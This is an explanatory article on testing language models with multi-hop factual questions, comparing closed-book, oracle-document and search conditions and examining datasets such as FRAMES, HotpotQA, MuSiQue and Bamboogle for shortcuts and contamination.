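# Testing language models on multi-hop factual questions: closed-book, with the right documents, and with search

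## Multi-hop questions and the three test conditions

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draw on two sources to answer a factual question. One is its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights without a document or tool. The other is text that a person provides or that the model finds with a search tool. Multi-hop questions are harder to answer from either source because they require more than one fact.

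A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, each of which is a hop. Naming the capital of France takes one hop, while naming the river that flows through the city of the Eiffel Tower takes two, because the answer depends on knowing that the tower is in Paris and that the Seine flows through Paris. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, used these two examples to explain the idea to the people who wrote the questions for their test set, FRAMES.

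A model may get a multi-hop question wrong because it lacks a fact, because its search tool misses the right page, or because it has everything it needs but combines the facts incorrectly. To find out what to fix, developers can have the same model answer the same questions from memory, then with the right documents provided, then with a search tool, and compare the scores.

### An example, worked through

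One question in FRAMES is who won the Oscar for best costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won best actor. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, lists DiCaprio on its web page *The 88th Academy Awards* as best actor for *The Revenant*, at the ceremony of February 28, 2016. The ceremony sixteen years earlier was on March 26, 2000, and the Academy's page *The 72nd Academy Awards* shows that the correct answer is Lindy Hemming, who won for *Topsy-Turvy*.

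Each of these ceremonies honoured the previous year's films, so the 2016 ceremony covered the films of 2015 and the 2000 ceremony covered those of 1999. Counting back 16 leads to the same ceremony whether the model uses ceremony dates (2016 − 16 = 2000), film years (2015 − 16 = 1999) or ceremony numbers (88 − 16 = 72). A model that mixes these counts ends up a year off. If it gets 2000 from the ceremony dates and then looks for the films of 2000, it reaches the next year's awards, where Janty Yates won for *Gladiator*, as the Academy records in *The 73rd Academy Awards Memorable Moments*. If it gets 1999 from the film years and then looks for a ceremony held in 1999, it reaches the previous year's awards, where Sandy Powell won for *Shakespeare in Love*.

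### Bridge questions and comparison questions

The DiCaprio question is a bridge question, in which one fact leads to the next. The question does not name the ceremony, so it has to be identified before anyone can look up the costume prize. The bridge entity is the unnamed person, place, thing or date that the first fact provides and that is needed to find the second. It is Paris in the Eiffel Tower question and the date of DiCaprio's win in this one, which also requires a subtraction.

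A comparison question requires comparing two facts. Krishna and colleagues give the example of how many times faster the second-fastest bird in the Americas is than the fastest human. Someone could look up the two speeds in either order and then divide. Real questions often mix the comparison and bridge forms. This one includes a short bridge, because one must identify the second-fastest bird before looking up its speed.

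The difference between comparison and bridge questions matters most when a model has to search. A comparison question usually contains the search terms for both lookups, while a bridge question omits what the model needs to search for next.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a model answers the Oscar question with "Janty Yates". Several quite different things may have happened.

The model may not have known who designed the costumes for *Topsy-Turvy*. A model working from memory can correctly place DiCaprio's win in 2016 and count back to the 2000 ceremony. If it doesn't know the designer, it can then use *Gladiator* instead, a far more famous film from about the right time.

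The model's search may have gone wrong. A query like "costume design Oscar 2000" could mean the ceremony held in 2000 or the awards for films of 2000, and a search engine may well return the page on the 73rd awards. The model then copies the name correctly, but from the page for the wrong ceremony.

Or the model may have had both correct pages and miscounted. It might subtract fifteen instead of sixteen, or it might mistake 2000 for a film year, reject the page on the 72nd awards, and give a name from memory.

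A grader marks all of these wrong. An end-to-end score, meaning the share of questions that the whole system gets right, does not show what caused the errors. Two systems can both score 60%, one because its search engine is poor and the other because it cannot count years, and a better search engine would help only the first. Reading the wrong answers may not reveal the cause either, as "Janty Yates" already suggests. Jenny Beavan is another example. She won the costume prize in 2016, for *Mad Max: Fury Road*, so a model that names her may have skipped the step of going back sixteen years. But she was also a losing nominee in 2000, for *Anna and the King*, so the model may instead have found the right page and misread it.

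Correct answers hide things too. A model that learned about Hemming in training can give her name after a search that contributed nothing.

### The closed-book, oracle and search conditions

To separate these causes, a tester keeps the model, the questions and the grading the same and changes only the sources the model can use.

In the closed-book condition, the model gets only the question, without documents or search, so a correct answer must come from parametric knowledge or a lucky guess. A wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacked a fact. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) further trained small open-weight models on the Wikipedia articles behind two multi-hop test sets. They then taught the models to write out from memory the articles that a question called for, and then the answer. On one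 of the sets, HotpotQA, about half of the wrong article titles belonged to other articles in the same collection, and the rest matched no article there. So a model can recall the wrong article, much as a search engine can return the wrong page. The text under a correct title could also be wrong. When Llama 3.1 8B had trained on one article at a time, the text it wrote under a correct HotpotQA title failed to match the real article 44% of the time.

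In the oracle condition, the model gets the question together with the gold documents, which the question writers marked as containing the needed facts. The oracle stands in for perfect retrieval, so Krishna and colleagues treat the oracle score as an upper bound on what a model could reach with a perfect search system. For the DiCaprio question, one page on each of the two ceremonies would be enough.

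Even with the gold documents, the model still has to find the right answer in them. The Academy's page on the 72nd awards covers more than twenty categories, each with a winner and most with several nominees. *Topsy-Turvy* also won for makeup, so a model that reads carelessly can answer with the makeup artists. But the gold documents also make the question easier, because a model given pages on exactly two ceremonies can pick the earlier one and answer correctly even if it can't do the subtraction.

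In the search condition, the model must find the documents itself. It may search the live web (live search) or a frozen collection such as a saved copy of Wikipedia (fixed-corpus search). This condition is the closest to how people use these systems, and a failure has more possible causes than in the other two.

For a single question, the pattern of right and wrong answers across the conditions already suggests a diagnosis.

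| Closed-book | Search | Oracle | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | The model could not answer from memory, and search supplied what it lacked |
| wrong | wrong | right | Search missed a page that the model could have used |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | The model misread or miscombined the facts, or the question or its gold documents are faulty |
| right | wrong | right | Pages from the search led the model away from an answer that it could give from memory |

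"Likely" is the right word because a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The top row also covers a model that can state each fact separately but fails to combine them from memory. Researchers measure this failure as the compositionality gap.

### Search gain, retrieval loss and reading loss

Over a whole set of questions, the same comparison becomes three subtractions:

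- search gain = accuracy with search − closed-book accuracy
- retrieval loss = oracle accuracy − accuracy with search
- reading loss = 100% − oracle accuracy

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions from memory, 65% with search and 80% with the gold documents. Its search gain is 25 percentage points (65 − 40), its retrieval loss is 15 (80 − 65) and its reading loss is 20 (100 − 80). These three figures and the closed-book score always add up to 100%, because each subtraction starts at the score where the previous one ended.

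Search gain measures how much the search tool adds to the model's closed-book score. It is a net figure, so the 25-point gain could mean that search corrected 30 answers in every 100 and made 5 others wrong. Retrieval loss is what better searching might still recover, which for this model is at most 15 points if the oracle score is a ceiling. Reading loss covers the failures that remain when the model is given the gold documents, including any caused by faulty questions or documents. A reading loss of 20 points therefore does not mean that the model misread the documents for 20% of the questions.

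These names are shorthand, and the causes are harder to separate than they suggest, especially when a model searches in several steps. If the model finds DiCaprio's ceremony but makes an arithmetic error and searches for the awards of 2001, it never sees the right page. Subtracting one condition's score from another's counts this as retrieval loss, even though the search engine returned results that matched the query.

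### How retrieval works

Retrieval means picking out, from a large collection, the few documents worth reading for a given query. The classic method ranks documents by keywords, and its standard formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. For a query $Q$ and a document $D$, it adds up a score for every query word $t$:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

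Here $f(t,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that is larger for words found in fewer documents in the collection, so "DiCaprio" counts for much more than "won". The constant $k_1$ makes each repetition of a word add less than the one before, so a tenth "Oscar" on a page adds little to the score. The last part adjusts for the document's length $|D|$ relative to the average length $L$, so that long pages do not score higher merely because they contain more words, and $b$ sets the strength of this correction.

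When the whole DiCaprio question is used as the query, BM25 retrieves pages about the actor and his films, because the rare words in the question are his name. The page on the 72nd awards matches "costume" and "design", but so does the page on every other year's awards. The question does not contain "72nd", "2000" or "Topsy-Turvy", which would distinguish that page from the others.

Dense retrieval matches queries to documents by meaning instead of by shared words. A neural network turns each document or passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and does the same for the query. The system returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It can therefore match "prize for film clothing" to a page that only uses the phrase "costume design". It does not solve the bridge problem, since the question still lacks the year. It may also confuse pages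 on neighbouring ceremonies, because their subjects are so similar that their embeddings are probably close together.

For bridge questions, searching again after reading helps more. Krishna and colleagues tested both a single search and repeated searches with BM25. In the single search, they scored every article in a copy of Wikipedia against the question and put the two or four best matches into the prompt, the text that the model receives. In the repeated version, the model wrote several queries, the system added the best new articles for each to the prompt, and the model used those articles to write its next queries. It answered after a set number of rounds. On the DiCaprio question, the first round can turn up the 2016 ceremony, and the model can then search for the costume prize of 2000 by name.

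A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, which results to open, how to rephrase a failed query, and when it has enough to answer. Searching repeatedly does not guarantee progress. When Krishna and colleagues gave their model no advice on planning its searches, its queries were too similar, and a search that started in the wrong direction tended to stay there.

### From supplied passages to search agents

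Researchers adopted these conditions one after another. The multi-hop test sets of 2017 to 2020, including HotpotQA, use a format that Prato and colleagues call open-book, in which the model looks for evidence in a collection of documents. The collection often includes distractors, which look relevant but do not support the answer. Later models stored much of Wikipedia in their weights, and researchers began to ask them the same kind of question with no documents at all. By 2023 and 2024 this had become its own research subject, called latent multi-hop reasoning. In 2024, FRAMES tested models on one set of questions from memory, with supplied articles, and with repeated search. Researchers now also test agents on the live web, where nobody fixes in advance which pages a model will read.

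## Choosing the questions: HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle

Comparing the three conditions is only useful if answering the questions requires every hop. If a question has two gold documents but a model can answer it from one, a search that finds only that document counts as a success, and a correct answer in the oracle condition does not show that the model combined information from both. Researchers have found many such questions in the best-known multi-hop sets, and a tester can use their methods to check any new set.

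### How crowd workers wrote HotpotQA

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles from paid online workers. In early trials they gave the workers arbitrary groups of paragraphs, but most groups were unsuitable for a meaningful multi-hop question. They then used Wikipedia's own links to choose pairs of paragraphs, because two articles are usually related if the opening paragraph of one links to the other. Given the opening paragraphs on Radiohead and its singer, Thom Yorke, a worker could ask when the singer of Radiohead was born. Yorke is called the bridge entity because he connects the two paragraphs.

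About a quarter of the tasks were to write a comparison question instead, about two subjects from the same list, such as the world's highest mountains. The number of hops these questions need depends on their wording. A reader can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the article on Iron Maiden alone, but needs both articles to say whether the two bands come from the same country.

The workers also marked the sentences that supported each answer, so HotpotQA has gold documents and gold sentences within them. Yang and colleagues put the easier questions into the training data, including 56,814 that their model answered correctly with high confidence. They used the harder ones to make a development set, for checking models, and two test sets with hidden answers. Each of these three sets has 7,405 questions.

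HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the model gets the two gold paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which Yang and colleagues found by searching Wikipedia for words in the question. This is an oracle condition with some irrelevant text added. The full-wiki setting is a fixed-corpus search condition, where the system has to find the evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles (more than five million).

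Yang and colleagues scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). If the correct answer is "Barack Obama" and the model writes "President Barack Obama", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, usually reported as 80.

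On the development set, the HotpotQA paper's own model scored 63.6 F1 with only the gold paragraphs, 58.3 with distractors added and 34.4 in the full-wiki setting. Crowd workers scored 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the model had a reading loss of 36.4 points (100 minus 63.6) and a retrieval loss of 29.2 (63.6 minus 34.4). Nearly all of the drop between the distractor and full-wiki settings was on bridge questions, where the score fell from 59.1 to 30.4. On comparison questions, which usually name both subjects, it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7.

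### Answering two-hop questions from one paragraph

Yang and colleagues read 100 of their questions and judged that 6 needed only one of the two gold paragraphs. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) found a much bigger problem. Its model, built on the 2018 language model BERT, processed the ten paragraphs of the distractor setting one at a time. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

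A model that cannot take a name from one paragraph and look it up in another still reached 67.1 F1, close to the 69.8 scored by the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was set up to protect. One gold paragraph states that the reserve protects bonobos, and the other gives the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the former name there without reading about the reserve.

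People can do this too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one gold paragraph missing, and the students still scored 82.1 F1. Others who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs to answer them:

| Questions out of 100 | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| 27 | Both gold paragraphs |
| 35 | One paragraph, usually because no distractor offers another answer of the right type |
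| 26 | One paragraph, because part of the question already identifies the answer |
| 8 | One paragraph, because the question really has only one hop |
| 4 | Not sorted, because the marked answer was wrong or ambiguous |

The third row includes a question about which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the other details aren't needed to identify him.

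The one-paragraph model did much worse on most comparison questions. It scored close to chance on those that require comparing two dates or two numbers, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first.

The 35 questions with weak distractors matter most for a comparison of conditions, because the number of hops they need depends on which documents are available. Another question of this kind asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, but Wikipedia has articles on many. The question can therefore take one hop in the oracle condition and two in the search condition. This raises the oracle score, and the gap between the two scores then looks like retrieval loss.

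Min and colleagues also tried to find better distractors. When they replaced the original ones with the paragraphs their model was most likely to mistake for the source of the answer, its score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on questions with such distractors, its score recovered to 60.1, though it still read one paragraph at a time.

### How MuSiQue filters out shortcuts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the questions in *MuSiQue* by joining single-hop questions that already had answers, rather than asking people to think of multi-hop questions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Two questions can be joined this way if the answer to the first is a named entity that the second mentions.

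Shortcuts are a bigger problem in longer questions. Suppose a model answers each single-hop question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, so that it gets all $k$ hops right with probability $p^k$. Suppose it can also answer the last question correctly with probability $r$ while ignoring everything before it. Adding hops lowers $p^k$ but not $r$. With $p = 0.8$ and three hops, working through the whole chain succeeds 51% of the time ($0.8^3$), so a shortcut that works 60% of the time is the better strategy. Trivedi and colleagues wanted questions for which $r < p^k$.

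MuSiQue used trained models to look for shortcuts. It removed the name linking each follow-up question to the opening question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave the models this masked question with its gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the models still did well, it dropped the question. It also gave the models the opening questions without any paragraphs, and dropped those they could answer from memory or by guessing. Only 26.5% of the follow-up questions and 74.5% of the opening questions passed.

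One HotpotQA question asks for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, Kurt Vonnegut, famous. It would have failed this test because only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out who wrote that book.

Trivedi and colleagues also gave each question 20 paragraphs instead of HotpotQA's ten. They took the distractors from gold paragraphs for other single-hop questions, which made them harder to tell apart from the evidence. Crowd workers then wrote the final wording of the questions. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with its single-hop parts and their answers.

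To test how well a model could still do with a shortcut, Trivedi and colleagues trained a one-paragraph model on equal numbers of questions from three sets. It scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. When they rebuilt MuSiQue without the filter, the score rose to 59.2, so the filter had removed a large share of the shortcuts. But only 79.0% of the follow-up questions passed when they repeated the filter's test on the finished development set with newly trained models, so some shortcuts remained.

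The longer questions can also be awkward. One four-hop question asks for the number of Germans in "the colonial holding in Aruba's continent that was governed by Prazeres's country", meaning Brazil. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) repeats the complaint that many three-hop and four-hop questions in MuSiQue are unnatural and hard even for people to understand. Its experiments use only the 1,252 two-hop questions in the development set.

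*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes how 2WikiMultihopQA's questions were generated by applying templates and logical rules to Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts. *ConRAG* (2026) explains that one rule turns "father of the father" into "paternal grandfather", which hides the bridge entity. The set has 192,606 questions, but templates leave patterns that a model can learn. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model on the paragraphs without the questions, and it still reached 50.1 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 18.4 on HotpotQA and 3.4 on MuSiQue.

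### Removing gold documents from current models

These experiments used models trained on each set, and current models have far more factual knowledge. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other two sets. They asked each question with all its documents, then removed one piece of gold evidence at a time and asked it again. A piece was one gold paragraph in MuSiQue and the supporting sentences from one article in the other sets. As a control, they removed a similar amount of background text instead.

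They summarised the results as the Behavioral Necessity Rate, which measures how often losing a piece of gold evidence costs the model a correct answer:

$$\text{BNR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{w_i}{g_i}$$

Here $C$ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with all the documents. Question $i$ has $g_i$ pieces of gold evidence, and $w_i$ is the number of them whose removal makes the answer wrong. A question with three gold paragraphs contributes 1/3 if the model fails only when it loses one particular paragraph. If every hop were necessary, the rate would be 100%.

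| Measure | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all documents | 87.4% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy with one piece of gold evidence removed | 65.4% | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy with background text removed | 87.3% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| Behavioral Necessity Rate | 27.4% | 16.6% | 17.0% |

Removing background text made almost no difference, so the drops came from losing the evidence, not from having less text. But the drops were small, and even on MuSiQue, most questions that had been answered correctly were still answered correctly after a gold paragraph was removed.

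It can survive because the model has memorized the answer, because another document contains the missing fact, or because a clue reveals the answer. To find out what would prevent this, Tao and colleagues rewrote the MuSiQue questions and evidence with invented names, and split some facts into several statements that the model had to combine. They also added false trails, each leading to a different answer. The rate rose to 94.4% in the rewritten set.

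A smaller test on 73 questions measured the effects of the changes separately. The new names and rewritten evidence raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, and the false trails raised it to 91.3%. This suggests that memory and weak distractors both helped the models on the original questions, although splitting the facts may account for some of the first increase.

Questions with invented names are little use for comparing all three conditions. They work only when the tester supplies the documents, because neither the model's training data nor the live web has anything about an invented person. With real names, a tester can instead run the removal test on the questions that the model gets wrong closed-book. If the model answers one of these correctly without a gold document, it probably hadn't memorized the whole answer. It more likely used a clue or another document, though it may have memorized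 just the missing fact.

### Bamboogle

Bamboogle is a set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions by Ofir Press and colleagues, who also introduced the compositionality gap. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), the writers read random Wikipedia articles and connected two unrelated facts about an article's subject. *BeamAggR* (2024) describes the questions as bridge questions similar to the two-hop ones in MuSiQue, such as the one about Namibia's presidents.

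Bamboogle's writers kept questions that a search engine answered wrongly. *OptiSet* (2026) explains that the evidence for each question is on Wikipedia, but typing the whole question into a search engine often fails to produce the right answer or gives an incorrect summary. Neither HotpotQA nor MuSiQue made this practical check that the answer was not on one easily found page. The check makes Bamboogle well suited to the search condition, because a system that only submits the question as a query is likely to fail.

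Bamboogle is also small enough for a person to read every wrong answer. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports 29 wrong answers out of 125 and sorts them by cause. In some cases the system had collected the correct answer but gave a different final answer. In others it stopped a hop too early or went a hop too far. Sometimes it identified the right entity, but the document collection supported an incorrect fact about it.

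Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so each one is worth 0.8 percentage points, and two systems can differ by several points through chance alone. It also comes without gold documents, so anyone running the oracle condition has to find them for each question.

The original check has also weakened with age. A search engine that failed on a question when Press and colleagues wrote it may answer it correctly today. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* notes that the questions had not appeared on the web before, but they and their answers have now been public for years. Newer models may have seen them in training, and a search agent on the live web may find the answer list.

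The search-engine check did not test whether a model could answer from memory either. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, point out that Press and colleagues assumed their multi-hop questions were unlikely to appear in training data, and did not check whether the entity named in a question and its answer often appear together. Bamboogle is therefore good for trying out a system and reading its mistakes, but the main comparison needs a larger and newer set.

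### A checklist for a question set

A tester can run these five checks on an existing set or a new one, ideally before comparing any models.

1. Remove one gold document at a time and ask the question again. Discard the question if a model that fails it from memory can still answer it, or keep it and label it as a question that needs fewer hops than intended. Tao and colleagues' control is worth copying, because a model may also fail simply because the text has changed. If the oracle condition supplies only the gold documents, add some distractors that contain other answers of the right type. For the question about the bonobo, that means paragraphs on other animals with former names.

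2. Look for answers that a model can guess. Yes/no questions are the simplest case, and according to *ParallelSearch* they make up 31.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA. Other guesses come from associations. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model might give that answer just because it has often seen her name near "United States". They dropped questions if the starting entity and the answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, and they also excluded those that a model could guess without the starting entity. Few testers can search that many documents, but anyone can replace the name with "someone" and see whether the model still gives the right answer.

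3. Look for answers that change with time. One HotpotQA question asks which team the most valuable player of a 2015 college basketball tournament plays for. The player is Buddy Hield, and the gold paragraph, from a copy of Wikipedia saved in October 2017, gives the Sacramento Kings. Hield has since left the Kings. A model that finds his current team on the live web is right, but the grader marks it wrong, while a model that copies the old paragraph in the oracle condition gets the point. The difference then looks like retrieval loss. Adding a date to the question fixes this, as does asking about a settled event, such as when Napoleon occupied Vienna.

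4. Check the answers and the gold documents. Min and colleagues found wrong or ambiguous answers for 4 of their 100 HotpotQA questions. Tao and colleagues excluded 7 of 80 MuSiQue questions because the question or its answer was ambiguous, incomplete or invalid. Gold documents can be faulty too. For *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), a language model judged whether the paragraphs that a search had found were enough to answer each hop of a MuSiQue question. Even when they included the gold paragraph, it judged only 81.7% of the hops answerable. Some of those judgments may be wrong, but they show where a person should look. So do questions that several strong models fail with the gold documents in front of them. Any faults that remain add to the reading loss.

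5. Find out how long the answers have been public. The test answers for HotpotQA and MuSiQue are hidden, so researchers often use the development sets instead, as *Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024) did. But HotpotQA's development set has been online for years, as *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) notes. Exposure can also come from inside a set. Trivedi and colleagues tried to keep MuSiQue's training and development questions fully separate, yet *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) excludes 22 training questions because they match a development question or one of its parts.

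A closed-book score is harder to interpret once the questions are public. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models film questions from CRAG, a question set from March 2024, without giving them any documents. Qwen2-72B, whose training data ends in June 2023, answered 24.4% correctly, while Qwen3-32B, whose data runs to mid-2024, answered 43.9%. On questions about fast-changing facts, they scored 5.4% and 22.3%.

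Lin and colleagues attribute most of the rise to newer training data, because the models' scores on a general leaderboard rose far less. The results don't show whether the newer model had learned the facts from ordinary web pages or had seen the test questions. Lin and colleagues' remedy is to generate new questions from scientific papers published after a model's training data ends. A tester can do the same with recent news or new Wikipedia articles, as long as nobody publishes the answers before the test.

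## FRAMES under the three conditions

FRAMES (Factuality, Retrieval, And reasoning MEasurement Set), the source of the DiCaprio question, was made at Google DeepMind by Krishna and colleagues. People wrote its 824 questions, each of which takes between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles to answer. One model was tested under all three conditions, so readers can follow the comparison from the writing of the questions to the diagnosis.

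### Writing the questions

Krishna and colleagues first tried to have a model write the questions, because people cost more. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro extracts from several Wikipedia articles and told it to write questions that required all of them. More than 30% of the time, the model made up a question or an answer that the articles did not support. It also struggled to write questions that needed more than four articles.

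Even the example in its instructions has a mistake. The question is which bird of the family Ardeidae went extinct around 1690, and the given answer is the dodo. But Ardeidae is the heron family, and the dodo was a kind of pigeon. The example is also supposed to combine three articles, yet all three facts are about the dodo, so one article on the bird would probably be enough.

Krishna and colleagues removed the faulty questions by hand and tested the same model on the rest. It answered only about 32% correctly. This showed that the instructions could produce hard questions, so the team adapted them for experienced human question writers.

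About 36% of the finished questions need two articles, 35% need three and 16% need four, which leaves about 13% that need five or more. The writers also labelled each question with one or more of five types of reasoning:

| Type | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple constraints | Finding the one thing that meets several conditions | Which airport is near the place where two particular US highways cross |
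| Numerical | Counting, comparing or calculating | How many times faster one bird is than the fastest human |
| Temporal | Working along a timeline | Who won the costume Oscar sixteen years before DiCaprio's award |
| Tabular | Reading a table or a Wikipedia infobox | How many runs the West Indies vice-captain scored at the 1983 cricket World Cup |
| Post-processing | Changing the form of the result | The year five years after the founding of North America's largest country, in Roman numerals |

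In the last example, Canada dates from 1867, so the answer is 1872, or MDCCCLXXII. A model can find the right date and still get the Roman numerals wrong. Multiple constraints is the most common question type (about 36% of questions), followed by numerical reasoning (about 20%).

FRAMES lists the articles behind each question but, as Tao and colleagues note, it does not label the hops. For part of the set, they had a model propose a chain of hops, with a quotation from an article to support each one. They ended up with 208 hops for 81 questions, or about 2.6 per question. *PILAR* (2026), a paper on retrieving evidence from document pages, counts 770 of the 824 questions as needing at least two hops, so the other 54 may need only one.

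*PILAR* also tested a model with only the gold page that contains the answer. The model did far worse than when it had the pages for the whole chain. Many HotpotQA questions can be answered from one paragraph, and this result suggests that FRAMES has less of that problem. But the result is an average over many questions, so some of them may still be answerable from a single page.

### Checking the answers

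Three months after collecting the questions, Krishna and colleagues had people check again that each answer was correct and that the listed articles supported it. They dropped 5.5% of the questions because the answers had changed since then.

To prevent more of this, the writers added dates to questions whose answers could change. One question, which now begins "As of August 1, 2024", asks which country held the football World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League. On that date, the last London winner was Chelsea in 2021, when France held the World Cup. Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, so a later win by a London club could change the answer.

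A date determines which answer the model should give, but the current Wikipedia article may no longer contain the old fact. Some questions also contain values that are now outdated, and Tao and colleagues dropped two from their 83-question subset for this reason.

Krishna and colleagues also removed yes/no questions. To make memorized facts less useful, they wrote questions that require a further step, such as a calculation. One asks how many years earlier the groundhog Punxsutawney Phil would have had to be alive to make a prediction in the same state as the US capital. A model has to use the fact that Philadelphia, in Phil's home state of Pennsylvania, was once the capital, then subtract one year from another.

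The extra step doesn't help if the model has seen the question with its answer, which is possible because FRAMES has been public since 2024. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of the information in training, which would raise the models' scores. Unlike MuSiQue, FRAMES was not filtered to remove questions that a model could answer from memory.

### The model that graded the answers

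FRAMES answers are free text, so Krishna and colleagues used a language model to grade them. They gave the model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked whether the response contained the meaning and essential facts of the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades matched human grades 96% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.889.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If most answers are wrong, two graders who mark nearly everything wrong will usually agree without reading anything. The formula is

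$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o = 0.96$ and $\kappa = 0.889$, $p_e$ comes to about 0.64. So chance alone would produce 64% agreement, and the model grader covered 89% of the distance from there to perfect agreement.

The remaining 4% would be about 33 questions in the full set. If the grader wrongly accepted the answers to all of them, the score would be 4 percentage points too high. Errors in both directions partly cancel out. If the grader accepts wrong answers equally often in every condition, the differences between conditions change little. It may accept some wrong answers because it only checks whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the response. For example, a model that names both Lindy Hemming and Janty Yates for the Oscar question could get the point.

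### The 2024 results

Krishna and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from May 2024. They searched a saved copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web to keep the search engine the same while they tested how well the model planned its searches, and to let others repeat the experiment.

| Condition | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40.8% | 26.3% |
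| One search, two articles | 45.2% | 28.8% |
| One search, four articles | 47.4% | 31.5% |
| Repeated search | 66% | – |
| Oracle | 72.9% | 66.5% |

Three smaller models ran only closed-book because they could not take in enough text for the other conditions. Gemma 2 27B scored 30.8%, Llama 3.2 3B 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 3B 9.5%.

A single search helped only a little because it missed most of the gold articles, another instance of the bridge problem. BM25 found 12% of the gold articles when it retrieved two articles per question and 15% when it retrieved four. The extra articles helped most on post-processing questions and on questions with multiple constraints, where the question describes several of the things to look up.

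The oracle scores show that Flash's main weakness compared with Pro was knowledge. Flash trailed Pro by 14.5 points when working from memory (26.3 against 40.8), but by only 6.4 points with the gold articles (66.5 against 72.9). A developer building a system with excellent retrieval would lose much less by choosing Flash, the smaller model, than the closed-book scores suggest.

### Searching in several rounds

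In the repeated search, the model alternates between writing queries and reading the articles that BM25 returns, then answers from everything it has collected. The settings are the number of rounds, the number of queries per round, and the number of articles per query. With five rounds of five queries, the model writes 25 queries and can collect up to 50 articles at two per query, or up to 250 at ten. It has to run six times in sequence, once for each round and once for the answer, which Krishna and colleagues point out is expensive.

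The first version gave the model no advice on how to search. With two articles per query, accuracy rose from about 45% to about 52% over the five rounds. This was a small gain for so many searches, and the model's queries show why. One question asks for the middle name of the US president who died on the same day of the year as Virginia Woolf. The correct president is Dwight David Eisenhower. The model found that Woolf died on March 28 and searched for presidents who died on that date, but then settled on Franklin D. Roosevelt, who died in April. It spent its last six queries on him, including two identical queries for his middle name and two identical queries for his death date.

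Krishna and colleagues then added a few examples of good query sequences to the prompt and told the model to think step by step and not to repeat a query. With these changes, the model found Eisenhower, and its accuracy on the whole set reached 66%. But the new prompt made little difference on many harder questions.

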